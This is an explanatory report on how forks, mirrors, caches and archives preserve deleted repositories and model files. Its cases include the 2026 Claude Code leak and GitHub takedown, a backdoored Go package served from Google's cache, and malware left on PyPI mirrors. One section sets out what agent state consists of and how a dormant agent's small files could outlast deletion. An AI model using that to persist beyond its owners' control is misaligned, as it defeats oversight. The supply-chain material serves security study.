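# Forks, mirrors and archives that preserve deleted repositories and model files

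## What copies are made of a repository, and what deletion removes

A repository is a folder of files on a host, together with the record of every change made to them. Programmers publish most open software in repositories on hosts such as GitHub. AI developers publish trained models the same way on model hubs, which are sites for sharing model files and datasets, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. An owner can delete a repository at any time. In a takedown, the host removes it after a request, a legal notice or a breach of the host's rules. The page disappears quickly, but copies often survive in other users' accounts, on private machines, or with operators whose software collected the files automatically and who may never hear of the deletion.

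Copies that survive deletion are useful when a small library vanishes and other people's programs depend on it, but they are a problem when the files are leaked source code, a malicious package or a model that its maker has withdrawn. AI agents raise a newer concern, because much of what an agent needs to resume its work is ordinary files, which can be stored in a repository like any others.

### Files and their hashes

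Git, the program that GitHub and Hugging Face use to track changes, stores everything under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Git puts a small header in front of the contents (the word "blob", the length, a null byte) and runs the result through a function called SHA-1, which returns 40 characters however long the file is. Identical files always get the same hash, and any change to a file gives it a different one. In an example from Git's documentation, a file containing "version 1" has a hash that begins 83baae61, and changing the text to "version 2" produces an unrelated-looking hash that begins 1f7a7a47.

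A file's name does not affect its hash. Suppose two unrelated repositories both include the third version of the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence, one as LICENSE and the other as COPYING. Both copies have the hash 94a9ed02…, so Git treats them as the same object. Anyone who has the text can compute the hash without consulting a registry, and Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, relies on this property for its own identifiers. If one repository's maintainer changes a single letter of the licence, that copy gets a new hash and becomes a different object.

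Gonzalez-Barahona, Montes-Leon and colleagues (2023), in *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)*, found identical copies of one licence text in 2,822,260 places, under 662 file names. They also collected 6,859,189 distinct files with licence-like names. Not all of those are licences, but millions contained a full licence text, compared with 498 licences on the standard industry list. Differences in copyright lines, spacing and capitalisation accounted for much of the excess.

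Folders and commits, the saved states of a repository, get hashes too. A folder's record lists the names and hashes of its contents. A commit records the hash of the top folder, the author, the time, a message and the hash of the previous commit. Changing an old file therefore changes its folder's hash, the commit's hash and the hash of every later commit. This makes tampering easy to spot and quiet removal hard. GitHub tells owners in *Removing sensitive data from a repository* that removing a file from past commits means rewriting all later history, and that a colleague with an old copy can accidentally put the file back with a routine update.

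When files are stored under a hash of their contents, an operator can block every exact copy of a file, whatever its name, by adding its hash to a blocklist. This is a list of hashes or addresses that the operator refuses to store or serve. An altered copy has a different hash, so blocking the original's hash doesn't stop it. Operators who want to share a blocklist also have to agree on a hash function, because the same file has a different hash under each one. Git's developers plan to switch the default for new repositories to SHA-256 in version 3.0, which has no release date yet.

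The largest files in a model repository are usually the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Git handles such large files badly because a full download includes every past version. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, the hub keeps only a small pointer file in the Git repository and stores the large file separately. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* adds that the pointer contains the SHA-256 hash of the weights, so weights have fingerprints, as licences do. In both cases, a small edit changes the fingerprint. In an example in Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, a commit renamed some internal labels in a 440 MB model file. The file's size stayed exactly the same, but its hash changed completely.

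The hub splits files into chunks of about 64 KB. It stores identical chunks once and shares them across repositories, as Hugging Face's *Deduplication* describes. Two repositories can therefore depend on the same stored bytes, and the host cannot erase those bytes for one without breaking the other. An archive of shared objects has the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Five kinds of copy

| Copy | Who runs it | What triggers the copying | Does a deletion at the source pass on? |
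|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Another account on the same host | A user asks the host for a copy | On GitHub, no for public repositories, yes for private ones |
| Private download | Anyone, on their own machine | A person or a script downloads the files | No |
| Mirror | Another operator, sometimes in another country | Software that keeps the copy in step with the original | Only if the operator copies deletions as well as additions |
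| Cache | A service that sits between users and the source | The first request for a file | Not directly, though the copy may expire |
| Archive | An institution that collects for the long term | Regular visits to the sources | No; removal takes a separate decision |

A host has more control over forks than over other copies, because forks sit on its own servers. Under the rules in GitHub's *Forks*, however, public forks stay public when the owner of the original repository deletes it or makes it private. After a deletion, an active public fork becomes the head of the group. GitHub deletes forks along with the original repository only when both are private. It also stores a repository and its forks as one connected group, which affects what happens to deleted commits.

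GitHub cannot delete copies that people have downloaded, and tells owners to send their colleagues instructions for cleaning them up. This works inside a company but is nearly useless for a public repository, because the owner has no complete list of the people who downloaded it.

Mirrors exist mostly for speed and access. The Chinese group 42ailab, for instance, keeps a copy of one compressed version of a DeepSeek model on ModelScope for direct download inside mainland China. The group explains in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* that it will not split the large files because the copy would then no longer match the original byte for byte, and users need that match to verify a mirror. An operator could also use the match to recognise the copy from a blocklist.

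Google runs a service for packages written in the programming language Go. The Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* calls it a mirror, but it works as a cache, storing a package version after someone first asks for it. The team deliberately keeps copies after an author deletes the source, so that programs that depend on the package still build. The team does not promise to keep everything. If the service cannot detect a suitable licence, it makes only a temporary copy, which may disappear some time after the original does.

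Archives are designed to keep material after its source is gone, whereas a cache does so only as a side effect of keeping builds running. Software Heritage's engineers say an archive's main aim is to "store facts forever". Their archive had gathered material from 186 million public sources by the time Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues drew their data from it in 2022.

These copies can also be copied. A user can download a model and upload it again under a new account, and an archive can collect a fork as easily as the original, so a count of the copies made on the day of a takedown may be too low a week later.

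### What "deleted" can mean

Deleting something from a repository often removes only a link to it. When an owner rewrites a repository's history to drop a commit, the commit disappears from every branch, but GitHub warns that it may still be accessible by its hash in cached pages, through pull requests (proposed changes) that refer to it, and in forks and downloads. On Hugging Face, deleting the pointer to a large file frees no storage space because the file itself is still there.

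A host can also keep files but refuse to serve them. Under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, which covers notices under US copyright law, GitHub disables access to content when, for example, a copyright owner claims an entire repository, or when the user has had a chance to make changes and made none. The user can then contest the notice, which suggests that GitHub keeps the files. Software Heritage calls its equivalent masking. *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive* describes a filter that withholds an object from the public, for instance while staff examine a removal request, but leaves it in storage.

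Erasing the stored data takes more work, and hosts restrict it. GitHub's support staff will run a garbage collection, which deletes data that nothing refers to any longer, but only if the data is sensitive, changing a password would not remove the risk, and no fork still refers to it. Hugging Face lets users delete a large file from the repository's settings and warns that this cannot be undone. Software Heritage saves an encrypted recovery copy in a dedicated place before removing objects from its main storage, its search index and several secondary stores, so a copy can remain even after a thorough removal. Each of these operators can erase only what it holds.

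A visitor may get an error page in all of these situations, so the page alone is weak evidence of whether the data still exists. Public announcements that something "has been removed" are often no clearer.

### Whether a copy exists, and whether anyone can find and use it

It is much harder to show that no copy of a file exists than to find one, because no search covers every private disk, so claims that a file is gone everywhere deserve suspicion. Traces of a file can also be mistaken for the file itself. The Go team keeps the checksum, or hash, of a package version even after the package has dropped out of the cache, and a Hugging Face repository can still hold pointers to weights that its owner has erased. Someone who has a file can use the hash to identify it, but nobody can rebuild the file from the hash.

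A copy may exist but be hard to find. People browsing the site will not see a commit that no branch leads to, but anyone who kept its hash can still open it. Search engines, package indexes, links in old discussions and sometimes the deletion itself make copies easier to find. GitHub warns that people with an older download will notice where the rewritten history differs from their own, and can use the difference to find what the owner wanted to remove.

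GitHub advises revoking a leaked password first, since that "may be sufficient to solve your problem". The password can remain easy to find in a hundred forks, but it no longer gives access to anything. Leaked source code has no equivalent remedy, because people can use it just by reading it. Model weights fall somewhere in between, since anyone can download them, but running a large model takes hardware that most people do not own.

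Whether people can find and use a copy has to be checked separately for each one that survives. A takedown can succeed without deleting any copies if it makes them all useless or very hard to find, but deleting the best-known copy may not be enough if a single re-upload is easy to find.

### What there is to copy when an agent stops

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The model does not by itself retain information between runs, so the agent depends on what it, or the software around it, has written down. Agent state is everything the agent needs to resume its work: notes, task lists, code, credentials (passwords and access keys) and access to a model. A dormant agent is one that is not running but could start again from stored state.

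In OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, these files are ordinary text. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes a folder that holds operating instructions, a persona, daily logs and a longer-term memory. The developers recommend backing this folder up in a private Git repository. To move the agent to a new machine, its owner downloads the repository and sets the program's configuration to use it. Credentials and transcripts of past sessions are stored in a different folder, which the developers tell users to keep out of the repository.

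Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for agents that separates the session (a log of everything that has happened), the harness (the loop that calls the model and passes its requests to tools) and the sandbox (where the agent's code runs). If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Access keys stay where the agent's code cannot reach them, for example in a separate vault.

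Both designs keep an agent's memory separate from its credentials for ordinary security reasons. A stray copy of the memory would therefore not include the credentials, if the owner followed the advice and the agent never wrote any credentials into its notes.

The parts also differ greatly in size. OpenClaw's editor accepts at most 2 MiB per file, and the file that describes the user has a budget of 4,000 characters. An agent's notes and code often take up between kilobytes and a few megabytes, in many cases less than a phone photograph. Weights are much larger. 42ailab lists two heavily compressed builds of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 80.76 and 90.89 GB, and the page *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* lists less compressed builds of the same model at about 163 and 282 GiB. At the top of the range, the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.56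 TB (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), more than 700,000 times OpenClaw's limit for a single file.

Size affects who keeps copies, although a single copy costs little to store. Hugging Face sells extra public storage at $12 per terabyte a month, so storing Kimi K3 would cost about $19 a month at that rate. The cost adds up for people who keep many models and many versions of each. The uploader of *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3, calls storage on Hugging Face "the main bottleneck". The remark comes from an appeal for donations, but the storage prices support it. Hugging Face also asks that large public uploads be useful to others, as measured by likes or downloads, which favours popular models over obscure ones.

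Small text files face no such filter. Storing a megabyte of notes in a fork, cache or archive costs almost nothing, and no operator has a financial reason to look at it. An agent's notes could therefore survive in more places than the weights of the model that wrote them. The notes are of little use as an agent without a model to run them, either from downloaded weights or through an account with a provider, which the provider can close.

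## GitHub forks and the Claude Code takedown of 2026

Forks should be the easiest copies to remove, because the host stores them all and records which repository each one came from. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice about leaked source code, and GitHub used those records to disable about 8,100 repositories. Within about a day, Anthropic withdrew its claim against all but 97 of them, and copies of the code were still easy to find.

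### How a fork network stores commits

An original repository, its forks and the forks of those forks make up one fork network. Each fork has its own branches, discussions and settings, and the owner of a public fork decides who can change it. But the forks share their underlying Git data. GitHub tells users that a commit pushed to any repository in a network can be accessible from the others, including the original.

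A new fork contains the same commits as its original, with the same hashes, so a second full copy would mostly waste space. When an owner deletes a fork, GitHub removes its page and branches, but a commit that existed only there can stay in the data the fork shared with other repositories in its network. Anyone who has the commit's hash can then open it through one of those repositories. GitHub shows a banner warning that the commit belongs to no branch in that repository and may come from a fork.

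Deleting the original has much the same result. When a public fork becomes the head of the network, the network keeps the original's commits, including ones the fork's owner never copied. Owners have more control over private repositories. If they remove someone's access to one, GitHub deletes that person's forks of it.

### Keys in deleted forks

In 2024 the security company Truffle Security tested how much deleted material people could still reach in this way. Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* describes three demonstrations. In one, the researchers forked a public repository, added a commit to the fork, deleted the fork and opened the commit through the original. In another, they deleted an original repository that had a fork. They could still read the original's latest commit through the fork, even though the fork had never been synced with that commit.

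The remaining demonstration involved companies that build a tool privately, then publish it while keeping an internal fork for features they don't want to release. Publishing the tool made earlier commits to the internal fork readable through the public repository. Later commits stayed private because GitHub splits the fork network in two when the original repository becomes public.

The team also looked at three much-forked repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 still-valid API keys, which are passwords that let programs use an online service, in deleted forks. Users had apparently pasted a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork. Because the team hand-picked the three repositories, the result can't give a rate for GitHub as a whole. In a separate case, a major technology company had accidentally published a private key for an employee's GitHub account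 that had significant access to the company's repositories. The company deleted the repository immediately after Leon reported the problem, but he could still read the key through a fork.

Leon reported the findings to GitHub. According to Leon, GitHub had designed the behaviour intentionally and documented it. Leon accepted that the documentation was clear but objected that most users would never learn how a network works. They reasonably expect deletion to destroy data and treat the separation between private and public repositories as a security boundary.

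Leon's claim that deleted commits stay accessible "forever" is slightly overstated, since GitHub's support staff can erase data in the limited circumstances described earlier, but it is close to true for a commit that a live fork still refers to. GitHub has kept the basic design and warns in its current documentation that commits can remain accessible in the network after a user deletes a fork. GitHub says only that internal forks move to separate private networks when the original becomes public, and doesn't mention commits made before the split.

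### What GitHub requires before it disables a fork

GitHub used to link a parent repository to its forks so that disabling one automatically disabled them all, as its *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) explains. A takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) could therefore remove forks it didn't name. In October 2014, GitHub began requiring copyright owners to investigate and name each fork. If a notice left some out, GitHub would split the network of linked repositories so that the unnamed forks stayed online.

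This is still the general rule. GitHub justifies it on the grounds that forks belong to different people, who may have changed the code substantially or may have a right to use it. There are two exceptions:

- If people are still forking a repository when the notice arrives, and the copyright owner has named every fork that exists at that point, GitHub also disables any forks made before it processes the notice.
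- If a network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of it without a complete list. The copyright owner has to swear, after reviewing a representative number of forks, that all or most of them are "infringing to the same extent as the parent repository".

GitHub does not investigate the forks itself. Its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says that the company "isn't the judge" and mostly checks whether a notice meets the law's minimum requirements. The sender makes its statements under penalty of perjury. GitHub has a strong incentive to act on a valid notice because the law shields a host from liability for its users' uploads if the host follows the notice procedure, and a single infringement can carry damages of up to $150,000.

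GitHub normally gives a repository's owner about one business day to fix the problem described in a takedown notice, but it skips this step when the copyright owner claims that the entire repository infringes. An owner whose repository is disabled can send a counter notice, and GitHub restores the repository after 10 to 14 days if the copyright owner doesn't go to court.

The copyright procedure covers only copyright, so it can't be used against a malicious package that its author wrote from scratch, for example. Under its separate *Government Takedown Policy*, GitHub accepts requests from official agencies if they identify the illegal content and the law or court order that makes it illegal. GitHub notifies the affected users, lets them appeal and publishes the request. It also limits the block to a particular territory where possible, so the repository may stay online elsewhere.

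### The packaging error of 31 March 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that gives the company's models tools for working on software. Its source code is closed, but Anthropic keeps a public repository for it on GitHub, which many developers have forked for ordinary reasons. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages.

On 31 March Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm and mistakenly included a source map of about 60 MB. A source map is a debugging aid that connects the compressed program users run to the code its programmers wrote, so anyone who had the file could reconstruct the original source. Bloomberg's *Claude Code leak* (2026) put the exposed material at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that the release process had some manual steps and that "we didn't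 do one of the steps correctly".

Anthropic said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leaked code was the harness, which connects the model to its tools, and it did not include any model weights. This limited the damage, but because there was no password to revoke, Anthropic could only try to remove the copies.

The security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the file early, and a post on X that purported to link to the code drew more than 30 million views. By early afternoon in New York, *Fortune* had covered the leak in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). The GitHub user nirholas published the source in the repository nirholas/claude-code, which other users began forking. Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 from npm and replaced it with 2.1.89. This stopped new downloads from the registry but did not affect copies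 people already had.

### One notice and 8,100 repositories

Anthropic's notice reached GitHub that evening. It named nirholas's repository and about 100 of its forks, according to Developpez.com's *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*. Anthropic's lawyer claimed in the notice that the entire repository infringed. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic also claimed most of the forks infringed to the same extent as their parent. The network had well over 100 repositories, so GitHub applied its exception for large networks and disabled the whole network.

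Developers who had nothing to do with the leak soon found their repositories blocked. Danila Poyarkov had only forked Anthropic's public repository. Daniel San's fork of it contained only skills (instruction files for the agent), examples and documentation. Another developer, known as Theo, had a fork whose only addition was a proposed edit to a skill. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the incident an abuse of the law.

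Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the repository named in the notice belonged to a fork network connected to Anthropic's own public repository. The sworn statement may well have been accurate for the forks of nirholas's repository, since people who forked it on the day of the leak probably wanted the leaked code, but it was wrong for the network as a whole. GitHub's standard wording compares forks with "the parent repository", which makes sense if the infringing repository started the network. Here the network also included Anthropic's own public repository and the forks people had made of it for their own work.

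Jenkins (2026) reports in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that Anthropic narrowed its claim within hours to one repository and 96 forks. Cherny wrote that the wider removal "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. GitHub then restored the other repositories, which was possible because it had disabled them without erasing the data. The affected developers were lucky that the mistake was so public. If Anthropic had stood by the notice, each of them would have had to send a counter notice and wait at least ten days.

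Anthropic sent one takedown notice, which GitHub applied to about 8,100 repositories, but many accounts get the numbers wrong. Jenkins refers to 8,100 notices, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* repeats the figure. Other writers treat all 8,100 repositories as copies of the leak. Only 97 repositories, or 1.2% of the total, stayed disabled. That percentage may understate the share of leaked copies, because the restored repositories could include forks of the leak that Anthropic hadn't named.

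GitHub publishes the notices and retractions it receives, with personal details removed, and an outside operator mirrors the collection. It includes an earlier case in which Anthropic used the large-network exception. In March 2025 the company complained about the repository dnakov/claude-code, listed about 190 forks and swore that all or most forks infringed. GitHub (2025) noted at the top of the notice that it had processed the claim against the entire network of 438 repositories, nearly 250 of which were not on Anthropic's list. For a second Anthropic notice dated the same day, GitHub (2025) used the exception for actively forked repositories and applied the claim to a network of 15.

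### Copies and rewrites that stayed online

Developpez.com reported that after the correction, several copies of the leaked code remained easy to reach on GitHub and others appeared on Codeberg, a German host. The US procedure does not directly cover Codeberg, so Anthropic would have to file a separate complaint there under different law. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) adds that people distributed the code on decentralised platforms, where no single takedown can reach every copy.

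The copies left on GitHub may have been forks that the takedown notice didn't name and that GitHub restored along with forks containing no leaked code, or they may have been new uploads outside the fork network. The published accounts don't distinguish between the two, and they don't establish whether GitHub separated the 97 disabled repositories from the network's shared data. If it did not, leaked commits could have remained accessible by hash through the restored forks.

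Before GitHub had processed the takedown notice, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin published Claw-Code, a Python rewrite of Claude Code's core made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It received 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in one day. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) calls it the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April.

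A rewrite in another language has none of the original's file hashes, so a blocklist of the leaked files would miss it. It can still preserve how the harness works, which is what competitors most wanted from the leak. In the past, translating half a million lines of code would have taken a team of programmers long enough for lawyers to respond, but Jin had a working version of the core architecture by the next morning.

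Whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright is unsettled. Its developers say independent audits found no Anthropic source code in it. Jenkins doubts this is enough, because a rewrite made with access to the original could count as a derivative work, and no court has ruled on the question. Anthropic's own rights are also uncertain, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Freire thinks Anthropic may still have a valid claim, with significant caveats. The same problem could arise with the notes and code an agent writes for itself, because a copyright notice requires a copyright owner.

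### Listing the forks or covering the network

A copyright owner who lists forks one by one will probably miss some, because checking takes time and people keep making new ones. A claim against the whole network covers the new forks, but also covers forks made for other reasons. Anthropic had both problems within about a day. Its broad claim disabled thousands of repositories it had no complaint against, and its narrow one left copies online.

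Other notices show how much depends on the network:

| Notice | Forks named | Repositories affected | How GitHub handled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | About 190 | 438 | Large-network exception |
| Anthropic, 31 March 2026 | About 100 | About 8,100 | Large-network exception |
| Anthropic, after the retraction | 96 | 97 | Named repositories only |
| WeMod, November 2026 | A sample reviewed | 102,000 | Large-network exception |
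| Take-Two, 1 December 2026 (VIctory) | More than 2,500 | About 2,700 | Active-forking exception |

The WeMod notice is the largest Van der Sar could find (*Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*). WeMod makes Wand, an app for modifying video games, and complained about four files in Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocks Wand's paid features. Wand-Enhancer's developer offered no ready-made download and told users to build the program in their own fork. Most of the 102,000 repositories were therefore probably near-identical copies, which makes a sworn statement about "all or most" of them much more plausible than it was in the Claude Code case.

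GitHub contacted some or all of the owners before disabling anything, and Wand-Enhancer's developer removed the four files from the repository and its history. When Van der Sar checked later, the original was online with about 1,100 forks, apparently made after the cleanup, while at least some older forks remained disabled. The developer of an active project has good reason to answer a warning from GitHub, but someone who once made a fork to build a program may not even remember having it.

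In late November 2026, people unlawfully obtained console versions of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and several projects on GitHub began turning them into a PC version. Take-Two, which owns the game studio Rockstar, chose to list more than 2,500 forks of one project, VIctory. PlayCentral's *GTA 6* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled the whole network of about 2,700 repositories because users were still copying the project. Take-Two had therefore listed more than nine in ten of the affected repositories. This shows that a copyright owner can list thousands of forks, presumably with software to collect the names, but not that anyone examined each fork, which GitHub requires.

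Take-Two filed 11 notices on 1 December, affecting more than 7,855 repositories, but GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC "commercial release" mentioned by Take-Two* (2026) reported that many other ports were still running on GitHub. A project that starts as a separate upload has its own fork network, so Take-Two needs another notice for each network.

A few large fork networks can dominate GitHub's yearly takedown figures. In 2025, GitHub processed 2,661 notices affecting 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. August accounted for 12,030 of those repositories, and a single notice that month covered 9,225. The yearly total is therefore a poor measure of how many people infringed or how many repositories anyone looked at.

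A broad notice harms the owners of innocent forks, but copyright owners have a reason to send one: wrongly disabling a repository is easier to undo than missing a copy. GitHub can restore a disabled repository in a day, while one missed copy can produce hundreds more. A broad notice is much less useful once copies exist outside the network, as they already did in the Claude Code case. Disabling some 8,000 extra repositories could not remove the copies on Codeberg or undo Jin's rewrite.

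A few safeguards could reduce the harm. Jenkins says developers have proposed that copyright owners pay a refundable deposit when they file a notice, which would give them a reason to check first. GitHub could also check who owns the other major repositories in a network before disabling all of it. In this case, it would have found the claimant's own public repository.

File hashes would be a more precise test. Exact copies of a leaked file have the same hash, so GitHub could in principle search a network for forks whose branches still lead to that file and leave the others alone. The search would miss edited copies, and GitHub's published rules don't provide for it. But it would have separated Theo's edited skill from nirholas's half a million lines of leaked code, and it would work equally well on new uploads outside the network.

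## A Go package that stayed in a cache for three years

GitHub can disable any fork it hosts, but other operators run the download caches, so deleting code on GitHub doesn't remove the cached copies. In November 2021 Google's Go Module Mirror, the cache for packages written in Go, stored a malicious package called boltdb-go/bolt. It was still serving that copy in February 2025, although the package's author had long since replaced the malicious code on GitHub with harmless code.

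### What reviewers saw and what developers downloaded

*Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reports that the package imitated BoltDB, a popular database module on which 8,367 other packages depend. Boychenko works for Socket, the security company that found the fake. The real BoltDB repository, boltdb/bolt, has been inactive for years. People often look for a maintained fork of an inactive project, so a copy at boltdb-go/bolt seemed plausible.

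The fake worked as a database but also contained a backdoor. When a program opened a database, the package connected to the attacker's server and ran whatever commands came back.

Go developers request a package by version number. On GitHub, a version number is a tag, which is a label on a commit, and the repository's owner can move it to another commit at any time. The attacker published version 1.3.1 with the backdoor, and Google's cache stored it when someone first requested it. The attacker then moved the tag to a clean commit. After that, anyone who reviewed version 1.3.1 on GitHub saw ordinary BoltDB code, but Go's standard tools, which have used the cache by default since 2019, still installed the backdoor.

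Google also runs a checksum database, which contains hashes but no code. *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched* (Hockman, 2019) explains that Go's tools compare each new download with this database, so that everyone who installs a given version gets the same files. The database keeps the first hash it records for a version, which for version 1.3.1 was the hash of the malicious files. The check therefore worked as designed, since it only tests whether files have changed, not whether they are safe.

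The clean code could never have replaced the backdoored code under the same version number. A developer who fetched version 1.3.1 from GitHub instead of the cache would have received an error because the hashes didn't match.

Boychenko describes the attack as an abuse of the cache. Valsorda, a professional Go maintainer, disagrees in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*. He blames GitHub's web pages, which display code that nobody has checked against the checksum database, and recommends that reviewers use tools that show the files Go installs.

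This is good advice for reviewers, but it understates how much the cache helped the attacker. Because the cache kept a copy, the attacker could show clean code on GitHub while still distributing the backdoor. Without that copy, moving the tag would have made version 1.3.1 impossible to install. Valsorda notes that attackers do something similar on npm, where a malicious package can link to an innocent repository. The risk exists wherever an operator stores packages separately from their source.

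### Why the cache keeps deleted packages

Google's reason for keeping copies goes back to 2016, when a programmer withdrew a small JavaScript package called left-pad from npm after a dispute over the name of another project. People had downloaded left-pad 2.5 million times in the previous month, and many large projects used it indirectly. Their builds broke, and npm restored the package within hours. Google's *Supply chain security for Go, Part 2* (2023) presents the cache as protection against a repeat. The cache keeps lasting copies only of packages with a suitable licence, but a malicious copy of an open-source package usually includes the original's licence file, so it probably qualifies too.

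The Go team warns authors that a bad release they have removed may still be in the cache, even if they deleted the whole repository. It advises them to publish a new version and encourage people to use it. Authors can also retract a version by listing it as withdrawn in the settings file of a newer one. Go's tools then stop offering the retracted version, but its files stay in the cache, so programs that already depend on them still build.

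In a December 2024 post to a Go mailing list, *"go-import" is great, we need "go-delete"*, Carr (2024) asked for a way to erase packages published under the wrong name or version number. Sean Liao first replied that this was impossible, then corrected himself, saying that the operators can remove the cached files but not the hashes. Ian Lance Taylor, replying from a Go project address, wrote that the system exists to ensure that "builds that succeeded in the past could be recreated in the future".

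When news of the BoltDB fake reached the same discussion in February 2025, one participant took it as an argument for a delete function. Liao replied that this would make matters worse, because an attacker could distribute malware and then erase the evidence. This is a strong objection, since the author of a malicious package should not control the only public copy. But Carr's problem remains, because an author who publishes something by accident has to ask Google to remove it, and Google has no general duty to agree.

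The checksum database is an append-only log, so nobody can alter or delete an entry without outsiders being able to detect the change. (In August 2026 the Go project fixed a flaw that had let a malicious download server get around the check, according to OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026).)

### Removal within about a week

Socket reported the package to Google and GitHub on 30 January 2025, according to Snyk's *Do not pass GO* (2025). The cache was still serving it on 4 February, when Boychenko published his findings. That afternoon the Go security team opened an entry for the package in its vulnerability database. The Go team's *Vulnerability Report* (2025), which covers every version, appeared the next day. By 6 February a participant in the mailing-list discussion had reported that the package was gone from the cache. A Google spokesperson then confirmed to TechRadar that the company had removed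 the package and that it was gone from GitHub too (*A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online*).

Socket's first request went unresolved for a few days, and Google acted after a reminder, which is weak evidence for TechSpot's claim that Socket "faced resistance from Google". The package stayed in the cache for more than three years because nobody had noticed it. Once someone did, a single operator could withdraw the cached copy for everyone who used the service.

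Go's tools also keep packages in a local cache on each developer's machine, which Google could not clear. But the entry in the vulnerability database can warn people whose programs still contain the package.

Few people seem to have installed the fake package. Jones, reporting for *The Register*, found only two recorded imports of it, both by one small cryptocurrency project. The real figure could be higher, because that count excludes private programs and Go doesn't publish download numbers. But Snyk's statement that the package affected thousands of organisations has no visible support, and may come from confusing users of the real BoltDB with users of the fake.

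### Copies left after a GitHub takedown

*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied a much larger campaign. In spring 2025, attackers copied legitimate Go packages into new GitHub accounts and added code that downloaded and ran malware as soon as a program imported the package. Bae and Yagemann first searched GitHub, partly by checking what else the attackers' fake accounts had starred, and found 2,113 malicious repositories.

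Bae and Yagemann then started from the cache instead, collecting 12.3 million entries from Google's public feed of cached package versions. They narrowed these to 60,232 recent candidates that shared a name with a package from another account, scanned the code and confirmed 2,289 malicious versions.

The two searches had 390 packages in common. By June 2025, the repositories for 74 of these had disappeared from GitHub, but the cache still served all 74 packages in July. The sample is small and comes from one campaign, but the result is convincing because Bae and Yagemann knew that each repository was gone before they downloaded its package from the cache.

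The headline figure of 99.4% is weaker evidence. In July, the cache served 1,577 of the 1,586 malicious versions whose repositories were missing from GitHub in August. Some of those repositories may still have been online in July, so the figure doesn't measure how many cached copies outlasted their source.

The GitHub search missed 83% of the malicious versions in the cache, so a removal list based only on GitHub would have been very incomplete. The search also found 1,723 repositories with no match among the cached packages. Many had probably never entered the cache because nobody had requested them through it.

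After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories and the Go team dealt with 1,377 package versions. This leaves 912 of the 2,289 versions with no reported removal. Bae and Yagemann propose a public record of every removal from the cache, with the version and date, so that outsiders could check what happened to the rest.

Google's cache still keeps a package that has vanished from GitHub until someone reports it. VPNCentral's *Go Typosquat Used One-Letter Package Mistake to Hide DNS Backdoor* describes a 2026 case in which the repository and the account that owned it had both disappeared, but the cache kept serving the malicious version until Socket contacted the Go security team.

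### Python mirrors that miss deletions

Mirrors of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, have often kept malicious packages after the registry removed them. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) traced part of the problem to mirroring software such as Bandersnatch, which could copy new packages without deleting those PyPI had removed. *IntelliRadar* (2024) adds that mirror operators received no formal notice when PyPI removed a malicious package.

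Two studies counted the malicious packages on large Chinese mirrors in 2024:

| Mirror | *IntelliRadar* | *Cutting the Gordian Knot* |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | 781 | 1,039 |
| Tencent | 168 | 1,225 |
| Douban | 53 | 1,219 |
| BFSU | 9 | 1,034 |
| Aliyun | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei | Not listed | 2 |

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) is the more recent study, but its scan took place alongside a test that ran from March to June 2024, so its counts may not describe the mirrors today. The studies also identified malicious packages by different methods, so the jump from 9 to 1,034 at BFSU doesn't mean that a thousand new packages arrived there within a few months.

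*Cutting the Gordian Knot* puts the total at more than 4,500 malicious packages, but this is the sum of the six counts, so a package on four mirrors is counted four times. The nearly equal numbers for Tencent and Douban, and for Tsinghua and BFSU, suggest that each pair held mostly the same packages. The number of different packages could therefore be as low as 1,225. People or automated programs had downloaded the leftover copies more than 200,000 times.

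The low counts at Aliyun and Huawei show that a large mirror can avoid accumulating deleted malware. Tsinghua and Tencent removed the packages after the researchers told them, which suggests that their operators had been unaware of the problem. None of these counts gives a typical delay in days. The closest figure is the 2023 study's finding that 72% of malicious entries persisted for a long time after discovery.

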